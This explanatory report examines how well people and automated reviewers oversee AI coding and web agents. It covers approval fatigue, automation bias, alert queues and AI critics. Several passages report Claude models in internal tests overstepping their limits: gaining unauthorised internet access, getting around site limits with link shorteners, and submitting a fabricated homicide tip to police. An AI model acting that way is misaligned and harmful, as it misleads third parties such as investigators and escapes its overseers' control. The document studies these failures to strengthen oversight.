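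This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit what its engineers spent on it. A broader study, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that review coverage had held up better. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use throughout the period, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. However, for both kinds, human comments per thousand lines fell by about half from their early-2024 level.

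Developers disagree about whether to resist this trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM is in the first camp, and its instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### What unchanged revert rates show

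He and colleagues did not find the rise in reverted changes that one might expect if less human review were letting more bad code through. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly across the company, and individual developers' share didn't rise after they adopted AI. In the week or two after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

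This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the number of defects stayed the same, because a team reverts only the mistakes it notices:

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of those defects noticed × share of noticed defects that the team reverts.

A team's revert rate can stay the same while defects become more common. Suppose 4% of changes contain a defect, people notice half of these, and the team reverts half of those it notices. The revert rate is 1%. If the share with defects doubles to 8% but people notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 1%. People could plausibly notice a smaller share when fewer of them read the code, and silent defects are the most likely to be missed. Teams may also repair a mistake instead of reverting the change, and some problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, may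 take longer to appear than the study lasted.

The company's bug fixes are similarly ambiguous. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers had used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or were repairing new ones.

Another, more favourable explanation for the flat revert rate is that the human reviews that disappeared had caught few serious defects, or that the AI reviewers caught the defects humans would have caught. The company's data can't distinguish either possibility from a rise in unnoticed defects.

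Revert rates also vary between agents made by different companies, so a good record for one agent isn't evidence about the others. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of public code repositories from December 2024 to July 2025, found that developers reverted 6.1% of the pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for those written by humans.

### AI critics for finished work

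An AI critic reads a finished change and comments on possible problems, which a person can then check. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the critic OpenAI built for Codex. It is separate from Auto-review, which judges actions before they run. The critic can search the whole repository and run code. In OpenAI's tests, it found more of the serious problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it read only the changed lines.

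OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall, the share of real problems that the critic finds, for higher precision, the share of its comments that are correct. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a tool that wastes their time, however many bugs it could find. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

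For example, suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If a correct comment would save only 2 minutes, as with a spelling mistake in a private notebook, it isn't worth making even if the critic is certain it's correct.

A high-precision critic mentions only the problems it is fairly sure of and passes over others, so a lack of comments is weaker evidence that the work is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without independent checking. A clean review could then mislead people in the same way as the passing checks in the silent-defect experiment.

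The critic and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the critic's computation, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. They measured this only on problems that people had already confirmed, so the test can't show how many problems both the critic and the people missed.

The idea builds on CriticGPT, an earlier OpenAI model described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had changed. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew where the bugs were. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that contractors would rank highly.

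CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review, so haste alone doesn't explain the difference. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could outperform the model.

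But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. In another test, contractors started with its critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer false ones. In Anthropic's approval experiment, adding a person to the automated reviewer also did little to improve detection, but it did help remove false alarms.

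### Whether people act on the comments

In OpenAI's own data, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex critic's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. A change suggests the author found the comment useful, although some authors may have followed a wrong comment because that was easier than disputing it. An ignored comment may have been wrong, or correct but too minor to act on.

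*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found much lower acceptance across many AI reviewers. In 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The 16.6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, which counts any code change made in response to a comment. The AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code longer and more complex than human suggestions did.

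Between 85% and 87% of the conversations started by an AI agent ended after its first comment. More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but they also requested tests, explained how the project worked and asked why the author had chosen an approach, which can uncover a misunderstanding that isn't visible in the code.

The same research group examined the effect on whole projects in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), using 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. In about three quarters of the projects, reviews became faster after AI agents joined. In one group of these projects, the time to a decision fell by 4.5 days from 10.4 days per thousand lines of code. The remaining projects, which had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers, showed no significant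 change.

People also reviewed differently when an agent started the review or several agents took part. The agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change.

Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality to match the gain in speed. They measured quality by looking for warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes, missing descriptions and decisions that took more than two days, rather than by counting defects. Reviews involving AI scored worse mainly because one warning sign is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that comments on every change always meets this condition, however good its comments are. The study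 therefore supports the claim that AI reviewers speed up decisions, but doesn't show whether more or fewer bugs get through.

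## Why reviewers miss rare problems, and what helps

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands in their prompts, and participants in the silent-defect experiment failed to fix 61% of the defects. Psychologists have studied similar failures since the 1940s, in radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists. Their experiments point to three causes: attention declines over a long watch, people report fewer problems when problems are rare, and people accept a machine's wrong verdict. A remedy for one cause can make another worse, so it helps to know which one is at work.

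### Decline over a long watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes his test in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white dial, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch.

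A 30-minute break after the first half hour fully restored performance. In another version, participants did worse overall when they had to watch while waiting for a telephone message, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Mackworth also told some participants to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*. They count the telephone call as an interruption and conclude that interruptions and performance feedback helped, but urging people to be attentive did not.

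Breaks can be much shorter than half an hour and still help. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Teams could also have two reviewers alternate half-hour shifts, which would give each of them roughly the schedule that worked in Mackworth's experiment. But Mackworth tested only two half-hour sessions with one break between them, so the result doesn't show that the schedule would work for a whole day.

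The research doesn't give a safe session length for reviewing agents. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline in vigilance typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, that half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes, and that it comes sooner in harder tasks. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a laboratory task that produces the decline within three minutes.

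These results apply most directly to someone who watches a running agent and has to interrupt it in time, because Mackworth's signal also disappeared if nobody noticed it. An approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for radiologists, who can examine an image for as long as they like. A user can still stop reading prompts properly, which may partly explain why the catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%. Breaks are still worth trying because they take little time.

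### Why people miss more when harm is rare

In an interview for TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, security chief Tony Garcia suggests that people approve AI output without reading it because perhaps 99% of it is fine. He calls this fatigue, but rarity can make people miss problems even when they aren't tired.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in images made to resemble X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

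Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations. A reviewer may be unable to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, or may be able to tell them apart but demand stronger evidence before calling a case harmful. The theory measures the ability to discriminate as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and the threshold for calling a case harmful, known as the criterion, as

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

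The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards "harmless", and a negative c means they lean towards "harmful".

Suppose a reviewer raises their threshold after seeing few harmful actions.

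| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 90% | 61% |
| Harmless actions wrongly refused | 10% | 1.1% |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

The reviewer is just as good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but the miss rate has almost quadrupled because they now judge actions harmful less often.

Whether this change is a mistake depends on how bad each harm would be. Take 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, with a loss of 10,000 for each harm and 20 for each wrong refusal, as in the earlier examples. Total losses are about 30,000 with the lower threshold and about 41,000 with the higher one, so the reviewer has become too reluctant to refuse. But if each harm caused a loss of only 1,000, the higher threshold would be much better, with total losses of about 6,000 instead of 21,000. People who adjust to how rare harm is without considering how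 bad it would be will be too lenient with the most dangerous actions.

The experiments mostly support the explanation that people raise their threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, this threshold (the criterion) rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while the ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) showed no consistent change. The rise may be somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably.

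Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of cases. Few went below 1%, where the base rate of harm from agents may well lie. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew as targets became rarer, so the effect could be stronger in agent review, but that extrapolates beyond most of the data. Visual search also differs from reading a command. Some searchers miss a target because they stop looking before they reach it, which is more plausible with a long script than with a one-line command.

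Feedback helped Mackworth's participants during a long watch, but Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Some experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback found the reverse effect, with people including more borderline items in a category as it became rare. A reviewer who rarely sees real harm could similarly start refusing trivial things. Telling reviewers about their mistakes is therefore probably more useful than confirming every routine approval.

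### Reluctance or inability?

The same formulas give a rough idea of what went wrong in Anthropic's approval experiment. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If they refused harmless ones as often as ordinary Claude Code users do (about 3%), their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. Auto mode, with an 89% hit rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, has a d′ of about 3.9 and a c of about 0.7.

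By these figures, the testers were reluctant to refuse and also poor at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Lowering their criterion to 0 would have raised their hit rate to about 65%, but they would also have refused about 35% of harmless actions, which no developer would tolerate. Encouraging people to refuse more often wouldn't help them tell the two apart. For that, they would have to read the commands more closely or get better information about them. The calculation is only a rough guide because the false-alarm rates come from other groups.

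Researchers still disagree about whether people become less able to detect signals during a long watch or more reluctant to respond. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis by See and colleagues, who found that d′ and similar measures of detection ability fell by an average of 0.71 standard deviations across 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these tasks make so few false alarms that the false alarm rate can hardly fall further. If people become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall while their false alarms stay near zero, so d′ falls even if their ability has not changed.

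To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added decoys, the names of animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and the decoys, people still became less willing to report a target over time, but the apparent loss of ability disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts, and that people who look away or daydream can produce a similar pattern, but they think rejecting every finding of reduced ability would go too far.

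To find out why reviewers get worse over a session, a developer needs to record both how often they catch harmful actions and how often they refuse harmless ones. If both rates fall, the reviewers may have become more reluctant to refuse, or they may have stopped paying attention. If they catch fewer harmful actions and refuse more harmless ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

### Planted test cases

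Airports try to counteract rarity by making threats appear more common. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that inserts X-ray images of weapons and bombs into images of real luggage. Many countries require it. When a screener spots a planted threat, the system tells the screener it was a test. Airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

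*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also make people better at finding real targets. University students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. In the final experiment, with 81 students, each block had 150 ordinary cases, 30 of which contained a target. One block also had 50 planted cases, all containing a target. Students found 68.7% of the targets in ordinary cases without the planted cases and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

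The gain was mostly limited to the kind of target that Becker and colleagues planted more often. For the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted cases, the hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, there was no gain for a letter that never appeared in the planted cases. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because planted cases drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing.

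If the same is true of agent review, planting commands that delete files might not help a reviewer notice one that sends out a password. A varied set of test cases would help, but each kind would then appear less often. Becker and colleagues think people might generalise across a familiar category such as weapons, but they didn't test this. Planted commands are also likely to be obvious, whereas many real cases depend on whether the user's words authorised the action.

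Developers would also have to plant many cases to match these experiments. If 1 in 1,000 real actions is harmful, adding 9 harmful ones per 1,000 would raise the share to about 1%, the level at which Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30%. Raising it to 20%, the baseline in Becker and colleagues' ordinary block, would take about 250 per 1,000, which would add a quarter to the reviewer's work.

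Becker and colleagues found that people improved even without feedback on the planted cases, probably because they came to expect more targets. They still recommend immediate feedback, because without it a person who misses a planted target learns nothing from the miss. Feedback on planted cases is less likely to make people complacent than feedback on every case, because it reminds them that targets exist.

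Evidence from real screening is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research showing that threat detection rose in airports that adopted planted images, compared with airports that didn't. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But airports that adopt planted images may differ in other ways, and detailed performance data are classified. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some planted images look unrealistic, so screeners could learn to recognise tests instead of threats. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

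A second reader also adds costs, and Becker and colleagues report conflicting evidence on whether it reduces the effect of rarity. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help, and neither did splitting the image into two smaller searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in later experiments, and only short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback increased detection. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

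Researchers have also told participants that they missed more targets than they really had. In experiments described by Caruso and colleagues, people who were misled this way became readier to report a target, and in a simulated mammography task they became too ready. An employer who did this to staff who review agents would be deceiving them, and would probably get more needless refusals.

Planted tests may be most valuable for measurement, because they let a developer estimate the share of harmful actions a particular reviewer catches. The escalation rule requires this estimate, and ordinary approval rates can't provide it. A test has to be harmless if the reviewer approves it, so the system should either replace only the command shown on the screen, as Anthropic's vendor did, or intercept the command before it runs.

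### Accepting a machine's wrong verdict

Automation bias differs from the effect of rarity because automated advice may lead a person to miss a problem they would have found alone. The clearest figures come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

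Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 80% and 20% for inexperienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone, because they may also have reached some of the correct ratings by following the machine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice greatly improved it.

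The machine in Dratsch and colleagues' study was wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a good automated reviewer would be. Automation bias could be harder to notice with a more reliable machine. In the earlier example, auto mode allowed about 9,950 actions, of which 2 were harmful. A person who agreed with every one of those verdicts would be right 99.98% of the time but miss both harmful actions. A developer can't detect automation bias from a human reviewer's overall accuracy, and needs to test the reviewer on cases where the machine is wrong.

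People can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Making reviewers more sceptical would therefore lead them to reject some correct verdicts along with the wrong ones.

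The medical results apply most directly to a person who checks finished work after an AI critic has passed it, because in both cases the person sees the machine's assessment before making a judgement. They apply less directly to Claude Code's auto mode, where the person has delegated the decision instead of deferring to a verdict on each action.

### Getting people to judge for themselves

One possible remedy is to hide the automated verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. The verdict then can't influence the reviewer's first judgement, and the developer can re-examine the cases where the two disagree. The reviewer still has to judge every case without help, so this saves no reading time. They may also abandon a correct answer after seeing the machine's, which is a reason to keep both answers on record. The mammogram figures don't measure how much hiding the verdict first would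 help.

Hiding the machine's verdict is difficult when people see only the cases it has flagged, because they can infer the verdict from being asked to review a case. A developer could mix in some unflagged cases, but harm would then be rarer among the cases people see. In the earlier sandbox example, 9 of the reviewer's 16 alerts were real, so adding 16 harmless actions would reduce the share of harmful cases from 56% to 28%. Harm would still be common compared with the search experiments, so adding these cases might be worthwhile. It would be less attractive in the example without a sandbox, where only 9 of the 109 alerts were real.

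Another option is to show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. Before an agent deletes branches, the reviewer could see which branches would be deleted, whether each one is on the shared server, and when someone last changed it. A message like "This command appears safe" gives the reviewer nothing to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, which suggests that easily checked facts should reduce automation bias.

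Explanations are less dependable. The same review reports that explaining an AI system's decision to people doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation can be convincing without giving the reader an independent way to check it. For a similar reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads.

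A system can also ask the reviewer for a reason before accepting an approval. Visual search experiments partly test this idea. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, who asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. The effect of rarity disappeared, and people often picked the real target when there was one. But this method makes people pick something in every case, including all the harmless ones. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

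Reviewers who are asked "What is the most dangerous thing this command could do?" might similarly look at the right part of the command and still decide that it is probably fine. It may work better to ask them something they can check, such as which files the command will delete or whether the user named the branch. People in the silent-defect experiment often failed because their checks weren't aimed at a particular risk, and a question like this at least gives reviewers one to check. But reviewers who answer it hundreds of times may start pasting in the same reply.

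A compulsory delay is a weaker version of the same idea. In some simple search tasks, people missed rare targets because they had got used to pressing "absent" and answered too quickly. Slowing them down, or letting them correct their last answer, removed most of the extra errors. In harder luggage searches, neither change eliminated them. A short delay before an approved command runs could let users cancel an approval they immediately regret, but it won't help someone who hasn't understood the command.

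### What watching an agent does to attention

Most of these experiments involve people looking at letters or medical images. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent. They built 16 web pages with manipulative designs, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an extra item slipped into a shopping basket. Twenty-two participants completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, on the other eight. The participants didn't know the study was about manipulation.

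Participants supervised Operator by watching a recording of it at work. They could let the recording play to approve what the agent did, or skip the rest to reject it. On 10 of the 16 pages, they avoided more of the manipulations when supervising than when working alone. They did equally well on 4 pages and worse on 2. Averaged across the pages, they avoided 85% of the manipulations when supervising and 72% when working alone.

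Much of that improvement may have come from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. Supervised runs went wrong most often on those same 5.

| Manipulation on which Operator stopped to ask | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
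| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Operator asked people at the right moments, but they often approved the manipulation anyway. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so the apparent decline on the registration page could easily be due to chance.

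Participants also avoided manipulations without noticing them. They often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Every page in the study contained a manipulation, so stopping was never a false alarm, but on ordinary websites the same habit would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising the agent, compared with 59% when working alone. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance, but the interviews also suggest that people noticed less when supervising. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, in which the supervisor follows the agent's path and stops looking at the rest of the page.

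The display added to the problem. It showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they often missed actions while switching between the two. Some read only the plan. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took their attention away from the page. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page which sections the agent read and which options it considered, but they didn't test this.

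The study is closer to agent review than the radiology experiments are, although participants used fictional personal details and couldn't take control of the recorded agent. Coding agents pose a similar risk, because a user who follows an agent from file to file may check each edit carefully but never open the file that the agent should have changed but didn't.

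## How much review a team can do

The escalation rule assumes that every review imposes the same burden and that a person catches the same share of harmful actions no matter how many cases they have already reviewed. Both assumptions soon fail when a team is busy, because cases wait for a decision or go unread, and people may judge the later ones less well.

### Why delays grow before reviewers are fully busy

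A person who needs 5 minutes a case can handle 12 an hour. If one case arrived exactly every 5 minutes and each took exactly 5 minutes, nothing would ever wait. Real cases arrive in clusters, and some take much longer than others. The simplest queueing model that allows for this (known as M/M/1) gives the average time from a case's arrival to its decision as

W = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of cases the person can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

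| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

Going from 9 to 11 arrivals an hour increases the work by 22% but triples the delay. A reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to get ahead on cases that haven't arrived yet, so that time is lost. When a cluster then arrives, the reviewer can clear the backlog only with spare capacity, which is 3 cases an hour when 9 arrive and 1 an hour when 11 arrive.

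The formula assumes one reviewer who never takes a break, cases that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and random review times, mostly short with a few long ones. It also assumes that no case leaves the queue undecided. Different assumptions would change the numbers but not the general pattern. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the average time to a decision would be 12.5 minutes at 9 arrivals an hour and 32.5 minutes at 11.

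Sharing a queue also helps. If two reviewers each receive 11 cases an hour in separate queues, they decide a case an average of 60 minutes after it arrives. If they draw from a single queue of 22 cases an hour, the average falls to about 31 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. This works only if both are qualified to judge every case.

When more than 12 cases arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 15 an hour, one reviewer would end an eight-hour day with about 24 undecided cases, and the next day would add about 24 more. The team then has to add reviewers, drop cases or spend less time on each one.

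Reducing false alarms can free more time than adding a reviewer. In the earlier example, an automated reviewer raised 109 alerts over 10,000 actions. At 5 minutes each, a person would need about nine hours to check them. With a sandbox, the automated reviewer raised 16 alerts, which would take 80 minutes.

### Alert queues in security operations

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, have dealt with this problem for decades. Software raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones to investigate.

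Published figures for alert volume vary widely, partly because some include all raw alerts and others only those left after filtering. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in these centres, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 a day.

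Only 0.01% of the alerts in that centre came from true attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% came from attempted attacks that hadn't compromised anything. In 49%, the software had correctly matched its rule, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. Many alerts were therefore technically correct even though the analyst had nothing to stop, so it would be misleading to call everything except the 0.01% a false alarm.

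Even after filtering, a small team has too many alerts to review. At the centre studied in *SherAgent* (2026), hundreds of high-priority alerts remained each day after software had filtered the stream and removed duplicates. Analysts in its user study needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that speed, 300 alerts would take between 50 and 100 hours, or roughly 6 to 12 full shifts. Reusing past decisions could save only some of this work, because more than half of the 596 alerts the researchers examined were of a kind that hadn't occurred before.

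Some alerts therefore never get a decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, calls their share of all alerts the uninvestigated rate. When arrivals exceed capacity, the rate can't stay below

1 − capacity / arrivals.

An analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert can examine 32 in an eight-hour shift. If 100 arrive, at least 68% go unexamined. An analyst who spent under 5 minutes on each could examine all 100 but might not find more attacks, so a team needs to track the attacks it misses as well as the alerts it leaves unexamined.

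Average workload also doesn't show how busy the worst hours are. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that the most serious failures come from sudden surges rather than the typical load. For example, a reviewer might be able to handle 12 cases an hour and normally receive 9. If 30 arrive in one hour, 18 are left over. The reviewer can clear only 3 of those an hour while keeping up with new cases, so the backlog lasts about six more hours.

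### Measuring what AI triage saves

An AI system can investigate alerts first and send people only the ones that look serious. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) scores such systems on both their miss rate and the share of all alerts they send to an analyst. Both measures are needed because a system that dismissed every alert would create no work for analysts but miss every attack. Like overall accuracy, the share of dismissed alerts that were harmless is not very informative when attacks are this rare.

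Automated review can save people a great deal of work. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review reduced the requests that reached Codex users from 720 to 3. Anthropic used a similar approach to search its own records after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. A person spending 5 minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 770,000 hours.

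The scan found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but four known cases are too few to establish a low miss rate. A scan that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

An earlier search had failed for a different reason. Anthropic had looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, but the set left out some that belonged there. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent AI evaluator, and they contained an incident from January of that year. Better triage would not have caught the incident, because its transcripts were not in the set being searched.

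### The cost of finding out late

A long review queue wastes time when agents must wait for approval before acting. If they are reviewed afterwards, a long queue gives any harm more time to spread and the agent more time to repeat any mistake.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several mistakes of the second kind. Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

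In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

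Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the police heard about it 9 days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Their website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The spam filter limited the damage more than two months before Anthropic knew about it. If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent those months following it.

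Anthropic ended the automated test after discovering the tip. The number of times an agent repeats a mistake before someone stops it is roughly

mistakes per day × days until detection.

An agent that made one such mistake a week would make about ten in 72 days. The published dates don't show whether an alert about the tip sat unread or no alert existed. More reviewers would shorten a queue of unread alerts, but they wouldn't help with an action that nothing had flagged.

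Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. The alert can wait in a queue without the agent doing further harm. But the classifier might not have caught the police tip, since that test used live websites on purpose and filling in a form isn't an escape.

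### When accuracy falls with load

The queueing formula assumes that the hundredth case of the day gets the same quality of judgement as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens if it doesn't. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a person. The probability that the person catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

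r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. Each further review lowers the catch rate by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% at the 65th case and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might attempt, such as installing a package, deploying code to a test server, and running a deletion command disguised by encoding. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. The set is deliberately difficult, with about two thirds of the actions dangerous.

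Turan set the penalty for letting an action from the "block" group run at 50 and for a needless escalation at 1. The guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too, so escalating almost everything would give the lowest total penalty if the human reviewer never tired. This was no longer true once Turan accounted for fatigue.

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
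|---|---|---|---|
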